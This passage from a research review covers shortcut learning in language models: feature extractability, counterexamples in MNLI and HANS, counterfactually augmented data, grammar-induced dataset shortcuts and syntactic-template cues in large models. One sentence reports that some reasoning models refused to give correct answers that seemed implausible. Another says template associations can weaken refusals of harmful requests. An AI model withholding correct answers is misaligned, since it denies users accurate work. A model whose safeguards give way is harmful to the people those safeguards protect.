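which is high when the strong feature is comparatively easy. In the number task, the ratio is slightly above 1 for "contains a 1", and networks learned that feature perfectly when 0.1% of the examples were counterexamples. For "first and last numbers are the same", the ratio is about 0.001, and networks failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues then tested models on English sentences, which the models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one version, every grammatical training sentence contained a negation word, as in *No student who was wrong ever resigned*. The counterexamples were ungrammatical sentences with a negation in the wrong place, such as *The student who was not wrong ever resigned*. The word "ever" needs a negation that applies to it, and here "not" applies only to "wrong", so a model has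 to use sentence structure to distinguish the two sentences.

They built 20 such datasets of about 2,000 sentences, each with a different combination of grammatical rule and cue. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model reached an F1 score above 0.99. The easier the strong feature was to extract, the smaller this share. The rank correlation between the two (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation) was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the strong feature was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it without any counterexamples.

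This would explain how a few hundred inverted pairs could be enough for BERT. If pretraining has made subjects and objects nearly as easy to extract as shared words, BERT needs little evidence to switch from word overlap to syntax. The networks of Jha and colleagues, by contrast, had to learn from scratch what a repeated number is. This account agrees with Min and colleagues' Missed Connection Hypothesis and adds a way to measure how close a model is to making the connection.

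The evidence that extractability determines which feature a model uses is indirect. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. They suggest training a model on parsing first, to make syntax easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples. Their measure of extractability also overlaps with the behavior they use it to predict. They calculated it by fine-tuning the whole model, and for the English datasets the strong feature's MDL came from telling counterexamples apart from sentences with both features, which the model later has to learn to do. They also didn't measure the extractability of word overlap and grammatical roles in MNLI, so the explanation of the inversion results remains an analogy.

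*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a different reason why pretraining might help. Pretraining hides words at random, so it sometimes hides the cue word, and the model learns to predict that word from its context. According to the paper, this reduces the model's later reliance on the word. This benefit wouldn't require the model to represent syntax well.

Researchers continue to develop the idea that models prefer features that are easy to describe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that the preferred feature depends on the amount of training data. Description length may explain this, because a complicated rule takes more bits to state but saves bits on every example that the simple rule gets wrong, so the savings grow with the dataset. This bears on whether the turning point in Jha and colleagues' task was 2,000 examples or 1% of the data, which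 they left open. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what makes a feature "simple".

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, and finds the same preference. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the measure is harder to apply to a model that only sees examples in its prompt.

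### Counterexamples already in MNLI

BERT already sees some counterexamples in ordinary MNLI, before researchers add inverted pairs. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full word overlap. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261, presumably with a stricter definition of a shared word.) To find out how much these pairs matter, Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap. HANS accuracy fell with each removal for every model they tested, and most models were close to guessing once 6.4% of the training data was gone. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

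That is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap. Pretraining was also necessary. After training on all of MNLI, including the counterexamples, a BERT model with random starting weights scored 49.9% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for the pretrained one. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a few examples but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen in the task.

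Of the 727 pairs, 85% contradict the general overlap heuristic but not the subsequence or constituent heuristic. BERT's scores on HANS follow the same pattern, with 75.8% on overlap pairs, 59.1% on constituent pairs and 52.7% on subsequence pairs. The inverted pairs had a similarly narrow effect.

The 75.8% figure is also a useful comparison for augmentation because it comes from BERT trained on MNLI alone, though for up to 20 passes through the data instead of three. Min and colleagues' best method averaged about the same on these pairs (75%) with three passes and 1,215 inverted pairs. The training programs differed in other ways, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the inverted pairs mostly strengthened something BERT could already learn from MNLI. Tu and colleagues found that the loss on high-overlap non-entailed pairs took more than 15 passes to approach zero,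 much longer than the average loss did.

A few counterexamples aren't always enough. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, has 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings. Models trained on it still did worse than chance on PAWS, a test set of pairs such as *Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?* and *Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?* BERT scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but climbed slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have deeper parse trees. The small number of examples BERT needed for HANS may therefore reflect HANS's simple templates as much as BERT's knowledge of syntax.

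Training BERT on related datasets at the same time raised its accuracy on PAWS to 45.9%. Most of this gain disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, but not when they removed counterexamples from the additional datasets. The extra data apparently helped BERT make better use of the counterexamples in the Quora data.

### Differences between identical training runs

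Two BERT models can learn different rules from the same data. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI development examples. But accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. The table compares the range for each construction with the average of Min and colleagues' 15 models trained with inverted pairs.

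| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 | Mean with inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Prepositional phrase | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Relative clause | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Conjunction | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Passive | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

(The last column is for 405 inverted pairs in the first row and 1,215 in the others.)

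In every row, the average model trained with inverted pairs did better than the best of the 100 models trained without them. Random variation between training runs can't explain that, although some of the gain came from answering "not entailed" more often.

Smaller differences may only reflect random variation between training runs. The standard deviation across the 100 models was 12 points for all non-entailed overlap pairs. Two single runs with the same training data would then typically differ by about 17 points (12 × √2), so a study that trains one model with augmentation and one without could easily report a gain of that size even if augmentation had no effect. Even averages of five runs would typically differ by 7 or 8 points. The ten-point advantage of passivization over inversion with the original premises is therefore too small to show that either is better.

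Some variation between runs only reflects which examples are in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT model on a paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test examples was only 0.21 points. The variation on HANS mostly reflects real differences between runs. With 1,000 subject-object swaps and an average accuracy of 19%, the choice of examples would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points.

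McCoy and colleagues suspect that the training loss has many local minima, which are sets of parameters that no small adjustment can improve. Several may fit MNLI equally well while handling syntax differently, and the random order of examples determines where a model ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that supports this, which found that the models that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate regions of low loss.

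Some models reached 55% without any added examples, so MNLI already permits a solution that takes some account of word order. Augmentation with inverted pairs may work by making the other solutions fit the training data less well. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues propose training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena, as well as models with stronger built-in preferences.

### Counterfactually augmented data

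People can also write counterexamples by hand, without a rule for each construction. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced counterfactually augmented data in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Crowdworkers had to revise labelled texts so that a different label became correct, without unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film became positive but kept the word "horror", which then occurred equally often with both labels.

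For NLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs. The next table shows accuracy on original and edited test pairs.

| Training data | Examples | Original pairs (%) | Premise edited (%) | Hypothesis edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Original | 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Original and edited | 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Original | 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

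With the same number of training examples, including edited pairs raised accuracy on pairs with an edited premise by 20 points and lowered it on original pairs by four. Editing the premise gives each hypothesis two labels, so a hypothesis-only model was less accurate when trained on the original and edited pairs (44%) than when trained on the SNLI training set (69%). Some of that drop must come from the much smaller training set.

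Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a linear model to explain why such edits might help. A hidden factor *z* influences both a causal feature *x*₁ and a spurious one *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the outcome, *y* = *ax*₁ + noise. A regression on both features then gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. But suppose the regression sees *x*₁ only with a measurement error of variance *v*. If *z* affects both features equally and the other variances are 1, their formulas reduce to

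weight of *x*₁ = 3*a* / (3 + 2*v*) and weight of *x*₂ = *av* / (3 + 2*v*)

With *v* = 3, the two weights are equal. Kaushik and colleagues compare measurement error to the imperfect representations that a neural network learns from limited data. On this view, a model can rely on a cue because it represents the real feature poorly, which resembles extractability. Editing *x*₁ independently of *z* breaks the link between *x*₁ and *x*₂, so *x*₂ gets no weight even if *v* is large.

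One study tested whether the words that editors changed carry the meaning by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that editors had changed lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

### How edits can strengthen a cue

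The argument assumes that editors change every feature that matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examined what happens when editors change only some. A later talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), gives an example with two training reviews, *The book is good* (positive) and *The movie is boring* (negative). An editor turns the first into *The book is not good* and the second into *The movie is fascinating*. A simple word-counting classifier now gives "book" and "movie" no weight, as intended, but it also gives "good" none, because "good" occurs once with each label.

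Joshi and He show in a linear model that partial edits can be worse than no edits. Let *m* be the share of the useful signal (in squared terms) that lies in the edited features. They conclude that the edits increase the error if *m* is below about 0.77. Their definitions seem to give a threshold of 0.5 instead, since the error works out to 1/6 without edits and (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)) with them. Under either threshold, edits increase the model's error when the edited features carry less than half of the useful signal.

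They then sorted the crowdworkers' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of one type. The comparison model was trained on 1,400 original examples. The "phrase replaced" type covers edits that change a short phrase and leave the rest of the parse tree unchanged.

| Training data (accuracy in %) | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
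|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| With word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| With insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| With phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped most on edits of the same type, and word replacements hurt on every other type. Insertions lowered accuracy on changed negations by 14 points. The number task gave similar results, but these come from a pretrained model and real sentences. Phrase replacements generalized better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other edits.

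Adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI when the total was fixed at 1,400 examples, while adding more edits helped less. Counterfactually augmented data worked better than the same number of ordinary SNLI examples up to about 2,000 examples, but worse beyond that. Joshi and He infer that crowdworkers keep making the same kinds of edit. The edits also didn't help the stronger model, RoBERTa, which scored 70.0% on MNLI with them and 73.8% without. BERT scored 60.2% with them and 59.7% without.

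The edits also made two well-known cues stronger. The shares below come from the slides of He's talk.

| Cue | Label | Share in the original examples | Share with counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Over 90% word overlap | Entailment | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Changing every label should have weakened these cues if the editors had left them in place. But the easiest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is often to add "not", which creates a new example with the cue and its usual label. Similarly, an editor who needs an entailment may copy words from the premise. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, models trained on the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on original examples. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

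A syntactic rule such as inversion keeps nearly all the words of a sentence, so it can't strengthen the overlap cue the way human editors did. But it makes the same edit every time, so an augmentation set built from one rule has very little of the variety that Joshi and He found important. If the rule adds a word, as with "may" and the label "neutral", that word can become a new cue.

Joshi and He propose two remedies. The first is to have a language model generate more varied edits by filling in different masked parts of a sentence. Crowdworkers would label the sentences afterwards, so nobody would have a reason to insert "not" to obtain a contradiction. The second is to change the training procedure to limit how much a model relies on the edited features, so that it could also use features the editors didn't change.

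## When sentence structure is itself the cue

When a rule rewrites many sentences in the same way, the new examples all share a structure, and a model can learn to link that structure to a label. For instance, when McCoy and colleagues withheld some types of HANS-like example from the added data, BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

Whether this happens depends on the labels of the new examples. It-clefts make up about 0.23% of MNLI sentences, which would be about 900 of the 392,000 training hypotheses, roughly 300 of them neutral. Li and colleagues added 13,000 clefted pairs with their original labels, so clefts remained uninformative. If all 13,000 had been neutral, the neutral share among clefts would have risen from 0.33 to

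(300 + 13,000) / (900 + 13,000) = 0.96

That would make clefts a stronger cue than full word overlap is in ordinary MNLI (0.89).

### Learning a grammar from the dataset

Researchers can find suspicious words by counting them, but they have to define a sentence pattern before they can count it. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, have a program work out the patterns from the dataset itself:

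1. The program learns a grammar from the training sentences, without their labels. The grammar has 96 symbols, which have no meaning at first, and a probability for each rule.
2. It finds the most probable tree for each training example.
3. It lists all complete subtrees, which are the parts of a tree that reach all the way down to the words.
4. It ranks the subtrees by how much they reveal about the label.
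5. It groups high-ranking subtrees that have the same top symbol and the same most frequent label.

In the first step, the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The probability of a sentence *x* is the sum over all trees *t* that produce it, and training adjusts the rules to maximize

Σ log p(*x*), where p(*x*) = Σ p(*t*)

A synchronous grammar builds both sentences of a pair from a single tree. Each leaf pairs a word of one sentence with a word of the other, or with nothing. For *A girl in a green shirt jumps in the air* and *A kid sits in a chair*, the grammar pairs "girl" with "kid" and "jumps" with "sits", and leaves "green" unpaired.

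The ranking uses mutual information. If *Z* is 1 when the tree contains the subtree and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is the label, then

I(*Z*; *Y*) = Σ p(*y*, *z*) log [p(*y*, *z*) / (p(*y*) p(*z*))]

This favors patterns that are both common and strongly linked to a label. The table shows some of the groups from four datasets. SUBJ is a collection of subjective and objective sentences about films, and QQP is Quora Question Pairs.

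| Dataset | Pattern | Examples | Usual label | Count | Share with that label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Rating in the text | "4 / 10", "1 / 10" | Negative | 429 | 96.8 |
| IMDb | Length of time | "30 minutes", "2 hours" | Negative | 1,412 | 76.7 |
| SUBJ | Mention of the film | "the film", "this movie" | Subjective | 980 | 86.3 |
| SUBJ | "His" and a noun | "his life", "his wife" | Objective | 1,628 | 80.1 |
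| SNLI | Subject replaced by an opposite | man → woman | Contradiction | 1,235 | 91.1 |
| SNLI | "There is" or "there are" added | a → there are | Entailment | 1,725 | 63.0 |
| SNLI | Prepositional phrase added | "to work", "on vacation" | Neutral | 1,411 | 71.4 |
| QQP | Different question word | why → how | Different meaning | 3,348 | 70.8 |
| QQP | Two how-to questions | how can → how do | Same meaning | 9,684 | 66.2 |

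Some of these patterns result from how the dataset was built. The subjective sentences in SUBJ come from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, which explains why "his wife" is a cue for objectivity.

Most of the high-ranking patterns still involve particular words. Friedman and colleagues also ranked the rules that contain no words, such as one for removing a prepositional phrase, and found them generally less informative. The grammar mainly helps by showing which words in the premise and hypothesis correspond. A premise about a man walking and a hypothesis about a human walking fit the pattern for a more general subject, but *A man is feeding ducks* and *A man is feeding a human* don't, although they also contain "man" and "human". When Friedman and colleagues ignored the alignment and counted only the words, they found more matching examples but a weaker link to the label.

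Ravuru and Srivastava also compared simple and complex cues. With a product of experts based on single words, BERT correctly classified 40.1% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS. With their own cues, which can involve both sentences, it correctly classified 54.3%. But the second figure varied so much across three runs (a standard deviation of 18.9 points) that the difference could be due to chance.

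### Examples that go against the pattern

Friedman and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 65,000 examples from SNLI or QQP. They compared accuracy on held-out examples where a pattern appears with its usual label to accuracy on those where it appears with another label.

| Pattern | BERT, usual label (%) | BERT, other label (%) | RoBERTa, usual label (%) | RoBERTa, other label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
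| SNLI, opposite subject | 96.9 | 61.5 | 97.3 | 76.9 |
| SNLI, opposite verb | 99.4 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| SNLI, "there is" added | 97.2 | 77.8 | 96.4 | 79.1 |
| SNLI, prepositional phrase added | 92.9 | 77.0 | 95.0 | 77.0 |
| QQP, different question word | 87.4 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| QQP, two how-to questions | 90.3 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 73.0 |

Of the 18 patterns tested, only deleting words from a question in QQP showed no drop for either model. Some figures come from very few examples. Judging by the training counts, only about 13 held-out pairs have opposite verbs without being contradictions. Such pairs may also be unusually hard for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

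Friedman and colleagues edited SNLI pairs so that a pattern appears with a correct label other than the one it usually accompanies. Some edits kept the pair's original label and others changed it. For example, they changed the hypothesis *A man is taking photos of a wedding* to *A sad man is taking photos of a wedding*. The new hypothesis still contradicts the premise, *A man taking photos of nature*, but added adjectives usually go with the neutral label.

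They also tried two ways of making BERT more robust. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a weak model, then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. He and colleagues' residual fitting was used with a bias-only model based on the grammar rules in each tree. The table shows how often BERT switched from a correct answer to the pattern's usual label.

| Edit | Edited pairs (sets) | Ordinary training (%) | JTT (%) | Residual fitting (%) |
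|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general subject (man → person) | 389 | 21.8 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Opposite adjective on another noun | 281 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| Adjective added to the subject | 1,470 | 45.6 | 39.3 | 29.4 |

Each set can contain several versions of the same pair and counts as an error if any answer is wrong, so the error rates would be lower for single edits.

Residual fitting removed over a third of the errors for general subjects and added adjectives, but almost none for opposite adjectives. In one opposite-adjective pair, the premise is *Two black dogs splash around on the beach* and the hypothesis is *The dogs are playing with a white ball*. A black dog can play with a white ball, yet BERT tended to predict a contradiction.

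Friedman and colleagues suggest that the training data has too few counterexamples to this pattern. They counted about 130 for opposite adjectives and 540 for added ones. They conclude that collecting more data may be the best solution for such strong cues. Syntactic rewriting could supply that data, but they used their edits only for testing.

Their method has limits as a check on rewritten data. Parsing two sentences together is slow, so they left out longer pairs, about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP. They also acknowledge that a single tree describes two sentences poorly when their structures are very different, which may be true of many active-passive pairs.

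### Templates tied to subject areas

Large language models can link a sentence pattern to a kind of answer, even though they generate answers instead of choosing from a short list of labels. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, frequently repeated sequences of word classes such as determiner, noun, verb. A template *t* is a cue for a subject area, or domain, *d* if p(*t* | *d*) is much higher than p(*t*).

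They separate structure from meaning by changing one or both. The correct answer to *Where is Paris located?* is "France", and the test uses four variations:

| Version | Structure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Kept | Kept | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonyms | Kept | Changed | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Random words | Kept | Destroyed | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
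| Paraphrase | Changed | Kept | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

A model that answers "France" to the antonym and random-word versions isn't relying on the meaning of the question. It may have learned the template, or it may have memorized that Paris goes with France. To distinguish the two, Shaib and colleagues also combine the same names with a template from another domain. A model that memorized the pair should still answer correctly, while one that relies on a link between template and domain should make errors.

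The training set has 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia, covering 17 relations such as a place's country or a book's author. Each relation has a single template of its own, so the template always identifies the relation. For countries, the sentence is "{place} is generally understood to have a fundamental association with {country}", and the model has to supply the country. The wording is deliberately vague so that its meaning doesn't reveal the relation.

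Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on these examples. They used both the base models and the Instruct versions, which are further trained to follow instructions. The next table shows the Instruct models' accuracy, first with the relation's own template and then with one from another domain.

| OLMo-2 Instruct | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
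|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The paper reports a mean loss of 0.51 ± 0.06, which matches the average drop with the training wording across all six models (three base and three Instruct). Neither model size nor instruction training prevented the drop.

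The results show that a model can learn to associate a way of phrasing with a kind of answer, but only the phrasing identified the relation in the training sentences. Given a template for stating what kind of thing something is, one model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Tarn-et-Garonne with its corresponding" with "river" instead of "France". Nothing in the sentence indicates that the answer should be a country, so it is debatable whether the model ignored the meaning. A stricter test would use training sentences whose meaning also identifies the relation.

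The low scores with random words are also hard to explain if the models relied on word classes alone, because these sentences have the same word classes as the training sentences. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a syntactic cue should produce high accuracy with both antonyms and random words. Some of the antonym sentences also stay close to the original meaning. In the antonym version of the country template, the place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from the country, which still implies a connection.

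### Tests of trained models

Shaib and colleagues then tested models without fine-tuning them. They used FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting data into fixed templates. It includes Sentiment140, which asks for the sentiment of tweets, and E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. For each example, they counted the templates that led to a correct answer as "in-domain" and the others as "cross-domain". The table shows accuracy for both groups after the researchers replaced words in the templates.

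| Model | Sentiment140, synonyms | Sentiment140, antonyms | E-SNLI, synonyms | E-SNLI, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 |

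Shaib and colleagues attribute most of the drops to the models' reliance on a link between syntax and domain. They think Llama-4-Maverick, which hardly changed on E-SNLI, had memorized the examples instead. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on this data.

The drops are hard to interpret because of how the groups are defined. Accuracy with the original wording is 100% for in-domain templates and 0% for cross-domain ones by definition. Replacing a few words with synonyms should preserve much of that difference, whether the cause is syntax, an unclear question or chance. The Sentiment140 results may also come from very few test cases, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's scores on that dataset, including those for random words and paraphrases, are multiples of one sixth in-domain and one ninth cross-domain.

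Shaib and colleagues also report that learned associations of this kind can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Word overlap in large language models

The overlap heuristic is weaker in large language models, but it had not disappeared by 2024. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on HANS with four kinds of prompt. Some prompts included three solved examples from MNLI, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows accuracy on entailed and non-entailed overlap pairs, in that order.

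| Model (accuracy in %) | Question only | With examples | With reasoning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 96.7 / 99.3 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 / 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 75.3 / 77.3 | 85.3 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 68.0 / 94.6 | 86.1 / 64.5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 | 78.2 / 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 84.4 / 84.7 | 76.5 / 94.7 | 88.3 / 58.6 |

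GPT-4 made almost no errors on these pairs, but it was right on only 73.5% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Reasoning lowered its subsequence accuracy to 61.3%, although it raised accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80% to 94%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their results don't show this for every model and heuristic. Without examples in the prompt, reasoning raised LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 40.7% to 69.7%, but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 53.8% to 44.7%. GPT-4 also remained sensitive to negation. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs to 54.3% when the hypothesis ended with an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red".

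With MNLI examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "entailment" almost every time. Other researchers found that examples help. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples and 73.2% with the largest number of examples tested. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that even one example greatly improved the results of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, and that larger models did better.

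The source of the examples may explain the disagreement. High overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI, whereas Madaan and colleagues apparently took their HANS examples from HANS itself, where overlap does not predict the label. Their models also had not been trained to follow instructions and may have needed an example just to learn the answer format. Madaan and colleagues found little or no HANS text in the training data of two models they had built, so memorization is unlikely to explain good scores in those models.

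In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, both with no examples in the prompt and with five. Adding graphs of the sentences' meaning to the prompt with no examples raised the score to 87% and produced 1,759 more "no" answers. If these figures cover all 30,000 pairs, accuracy must have risen by about 11 points on non-entailed pairs and fallen by about one point on entailed ones, so the extra "no" answers were mostly correct. Small models still have more trouble. For example, Gemma 3 1B did little better than guessing in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*.

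Tests other than HANS also suggest that models use surface features. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on inferences involving metaphors tended to be lower when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. The low-overlap sentences also tended to be longer, so overlap may not be the cause. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists overlap above 80% and speculative words such as "might" as features that push models toward "entailment", although Li and colleagues' rewrites linked "may" to "neutral".

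*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests structure more directly, using sentences with one clause inside another. It compares plausible and implausible sentences with identical structure. A model that parsed them correctly should handle both equally well, but models often relied on plausibility instead. Reasoning models were more accurate, though some refused to give correct answers that were implausible.

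GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so these HANS results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 still rely on word overlap.

### Varying the structure of training data

Shaib and colleagues recommend making training data syntactically diverse within each domain, but they did not test this. No published trial appears to have tested whether it makes large language models rely less on sentence structure as a cue. The closest evidence is Joshi and He's finding that increasing the variety of edits helped a smaller model more than increasing their number.

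Diversity within a domain may not be enough. Suppose there are 17 equally common relations with one template each. A template is then 17 times as frequent within its own relation as in the whole dataset:

p(*t* | *d*) / p(*t*) = 1 / (1/17) = 17

If each relation has ten templates that no other relation uses, the ratio is (1/10) / (1/170), which is still 17. Each template is rarer and perhaps harder to learn, but it identifies the relation perfectly. If all relations use the same ten templates equally often, the ratio drops to 1 and the template carries no information about the relation.

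Applying the same set of syntactic rewrites in every domain and to every label could produce training data in which sentence structure is not tied to either. Because the rules fit some sentences better than others, developers would have to check afterwards how often each structure appears in each domain and with each label. Methods that keep sentence structure fixed, such as SALAD, would leave the link between structure and domain or label in place.

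Another option is to tell the model during training which rule to follow. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, train on three versions of each example: the original, one with correct advice about the task, and one with misleading advice. The loss is

*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

where *L*₀, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses on the three versions. Training makes the correct answer more probable with correct advice and less probable with misleading advice.

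In one experiment, two numbers predicted the answer equally well, and the advice specified which one to use. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 96.3%, even though the test questions contained no advice. A harder test used medical cases with a suggested diagnosis that was usually right in training but wrong in testing. The method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, compared with 68.2% on the same cases without the suggestion.
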